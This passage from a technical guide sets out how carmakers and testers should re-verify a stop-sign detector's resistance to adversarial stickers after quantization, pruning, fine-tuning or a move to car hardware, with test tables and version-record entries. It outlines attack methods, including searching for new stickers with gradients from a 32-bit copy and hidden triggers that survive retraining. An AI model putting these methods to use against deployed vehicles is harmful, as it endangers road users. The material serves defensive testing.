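*Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* reports that networks trained to resist patches can fail at quantization settings not included in their training. A supplier that demonstrates a defence at 32 bits should therefore have to demonstrate it again at 8 bits. The supplier should also test with printed patches, because measurements of these on quantized detectors are hard to find.

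### Pruning and fine-tuning

Pruning sets some weights to zero, which can change the network's scores more than rounding does. There is little evidence about how it affects robustness to adversarial stickers. It can also cause errors in verification tools. Jia and Rinard mention reports that MIPVerify returned invalid numbers for pruned networks. The simplest solution is to prune the network before testing and verifying it.

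Fine-tuning can remove robustness without affecting ordinary accuracy. If the supplier trained the original network on attacked signs but fine-tunes it only on ordinary ones, nothing in the new training preserves its resistance to attacks. The opposite can also happen, and there is too little published evidence to predict the outcome for a particular detector.

Replaying only old attacks on a retrained network can be misleading. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three of their manipulated networks, the success rates of the hidden triggers fell from about 100% to 24%, 18% and 5%. Someone who replayed only those triggers might have thought the problem was nearly solved. But a search through 1,000 inputs still found between 88 and 126 patterns per network of the kind that change answers after compilation in ordinary networks. These attacks exploit compilation rather than printed stickers,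 but retraining could likewise stop an old sticker from working while a new one still succeeds.

For networks that keep learning in use, ISO's draft of Part 3 requires tests on both the previous and the updated data. Testing on both is sensible after any fine-tuning. If a carmaker retrains its detector to recognise Japan's triangular stop signs, the tester should test it on octagonal ones again.

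### Checking the version in the car

For the move to the car's hardware, the same ISO draft recommends statistical tests to check that the network still meets the thresholds from the original validation after a change of arithmetic or software. The assessment must take into account the arithmetic of each operation and any reordering, where these apply. Suppose the detector must find the altered sign in 90% of frames. If the 32-bit network finds it in 93% and the 8-bit version in 88%, the 8-bit version fails. Because ISO only recommends these tests, the contract should make them compulsory.

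The tester can check a new version as follows:

1. **Run the final file on the car's chip.** The chip should process one frame at a time, as it does on the road. In one of the checks by Li and colleagues, processing images singly instead of in batches changed 4 of 25,088 answers. That is a tiny share, but it shows that even the batch size is part of the version.
2. **Replay recorded approaches.** The 59 dry-road approaches in STOP-01 provide about 7,500 frames between 83 m and 25.84 m. The tester runs them through the accepted version and the new one, then compares the answers frame by frame and the distance at which each version first recognises the sign.
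3. **Set a numerical margin.** *TAO* (2025) sets a tolerance for each operation from mathematical limits on rounding and from measured errors. This helps engineers find the operation responsible when two versions disagree. A measured tolerance is good enough for such a comparison, but a proof needs a limit that holds for every permitted image.
4. **Search for a new sticker.** The old sticker is a useful starting point, but the search has to continue on the new version. If 8-bit rounding blocks the gradients, the tester can calculate them on a 32-bit copy and try each candidate on the car's chip. At 30 frames per second, the chip can check 108,000 images an hour.

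Each comparison should use the version that passed the full test as its baseline, not the previous release. Otherwise, ten updates that each lose one percentage point would all pass, even though the detector had lost ten points in total.

### Reusing a proof

A supplier can sometimes reuse an existing proof for a new version of the network. If the proof guarantees a gap of 0.3 between the scores, and the supplier can show that the new version changes no score by more than 0.1 for any permitted image, the old proof still holds. Measuring the largest change on sample images is not enough, because the scores could change more on a permitted image outside the sample.

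Some proofs can also be reused in part. Many tools calculate bounds on the values in each layer in turn. If fine-tuning changes only the last two layers, the bounds for the earlier layers remain valid as long as the compiler has not changed their arithmetic. For a fast method such as Murray's, it is easier to repeat the whole proof, since a thousand images take only seconds.

### Which changes need a new test

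A full run of STOP-01 takes about 16 hours of driving. With monthly updates on two types of chip, testing every version would take 384 hours of driving a year, plus the time to search for a new sticker for each software version, which STOP-01 requires. The contract therefore has to define which changes create a new version.

| Change | Tests before release |
|---|---|
| New compiler or driver; same weights, precision and chip | Replay the recorded approaches; treat as a new version if over 0.1% of answers change or the car recognises any sign too late |
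| New type of chip | The same replay, plus a short search starting from the old sticker |
| Lower precision, pruning or any new weights | New version: full sticker search and STOP-01 |
| New tracker, planner or braking limits | New version, because the best sticker depends on the whole car |
| New camera or lens | New version, and a new check of the simulator |
| Urgent repair of a known weakness | Replay and short search; full search and STOP-01 within 30 days |

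The row for urgent repairs is a compromise. A repair for a known weakness shouldn't have to wait for dry weather at the test track, but without a deadline for the track tests, the supplier could avoid them by calling every update urgent.

Some cars may run an old version for months because their owners haven't installed the update. The old result still applies to those cars, and the new result applies only to cars with the new version, so the carmaker needs a record of which version each car runs. ISO also requires regular checks during operation, using recent data and the original thresholds, even if the weights stay the same. These checks can reveal that roads or signs have changed, but finding new attacks still requires a search.

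### The version entry for the stop sign

A name or a standard exchange file is not enough to identify a network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that common exchange formats hide number types and optimisations. These details can matter even for one simple function. In theory, the SoftSign activation function never decreases, but in 32-bit arithmetic it sometimes does.

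The carmaker can complete part V of the requirement with these provisional entries:

| Entry | Provisional value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A cryptographic hash (digital fingerprint) of the compiled network and of the other driving software | Changes if a single bit changes |
| Build record | Weights, compiler and its settings, precision of each layer, and the images used to set the 8-bit ranges | Lets engineers trace a difference to its cause |
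| Hardware | Chip type, driver version, one frame at a time | All three can affect the outputs |
| Camera | 30 frames per second, focal length of 2,000 pixels | Determines how the sign and sticker appear |
| Object of the test | The final compiled file on the car's chip | Tests on the training computer can miss faults |
| Agreement after a minor change | At most 0.1% of answers differ on recorded approaches to altered signs | A larger difference makes it a new version |
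| Margin for proofs | A guaranteed gap of more than 2D, with D proved for every permitted image | Rounding then can't reverse the decision |
| Reference version | The last one to pass the full test | Prevents small losses from adding up |
| End of validity | Any change that creates a new version, or 12 months | Attacks can improve even if the car stays the same |
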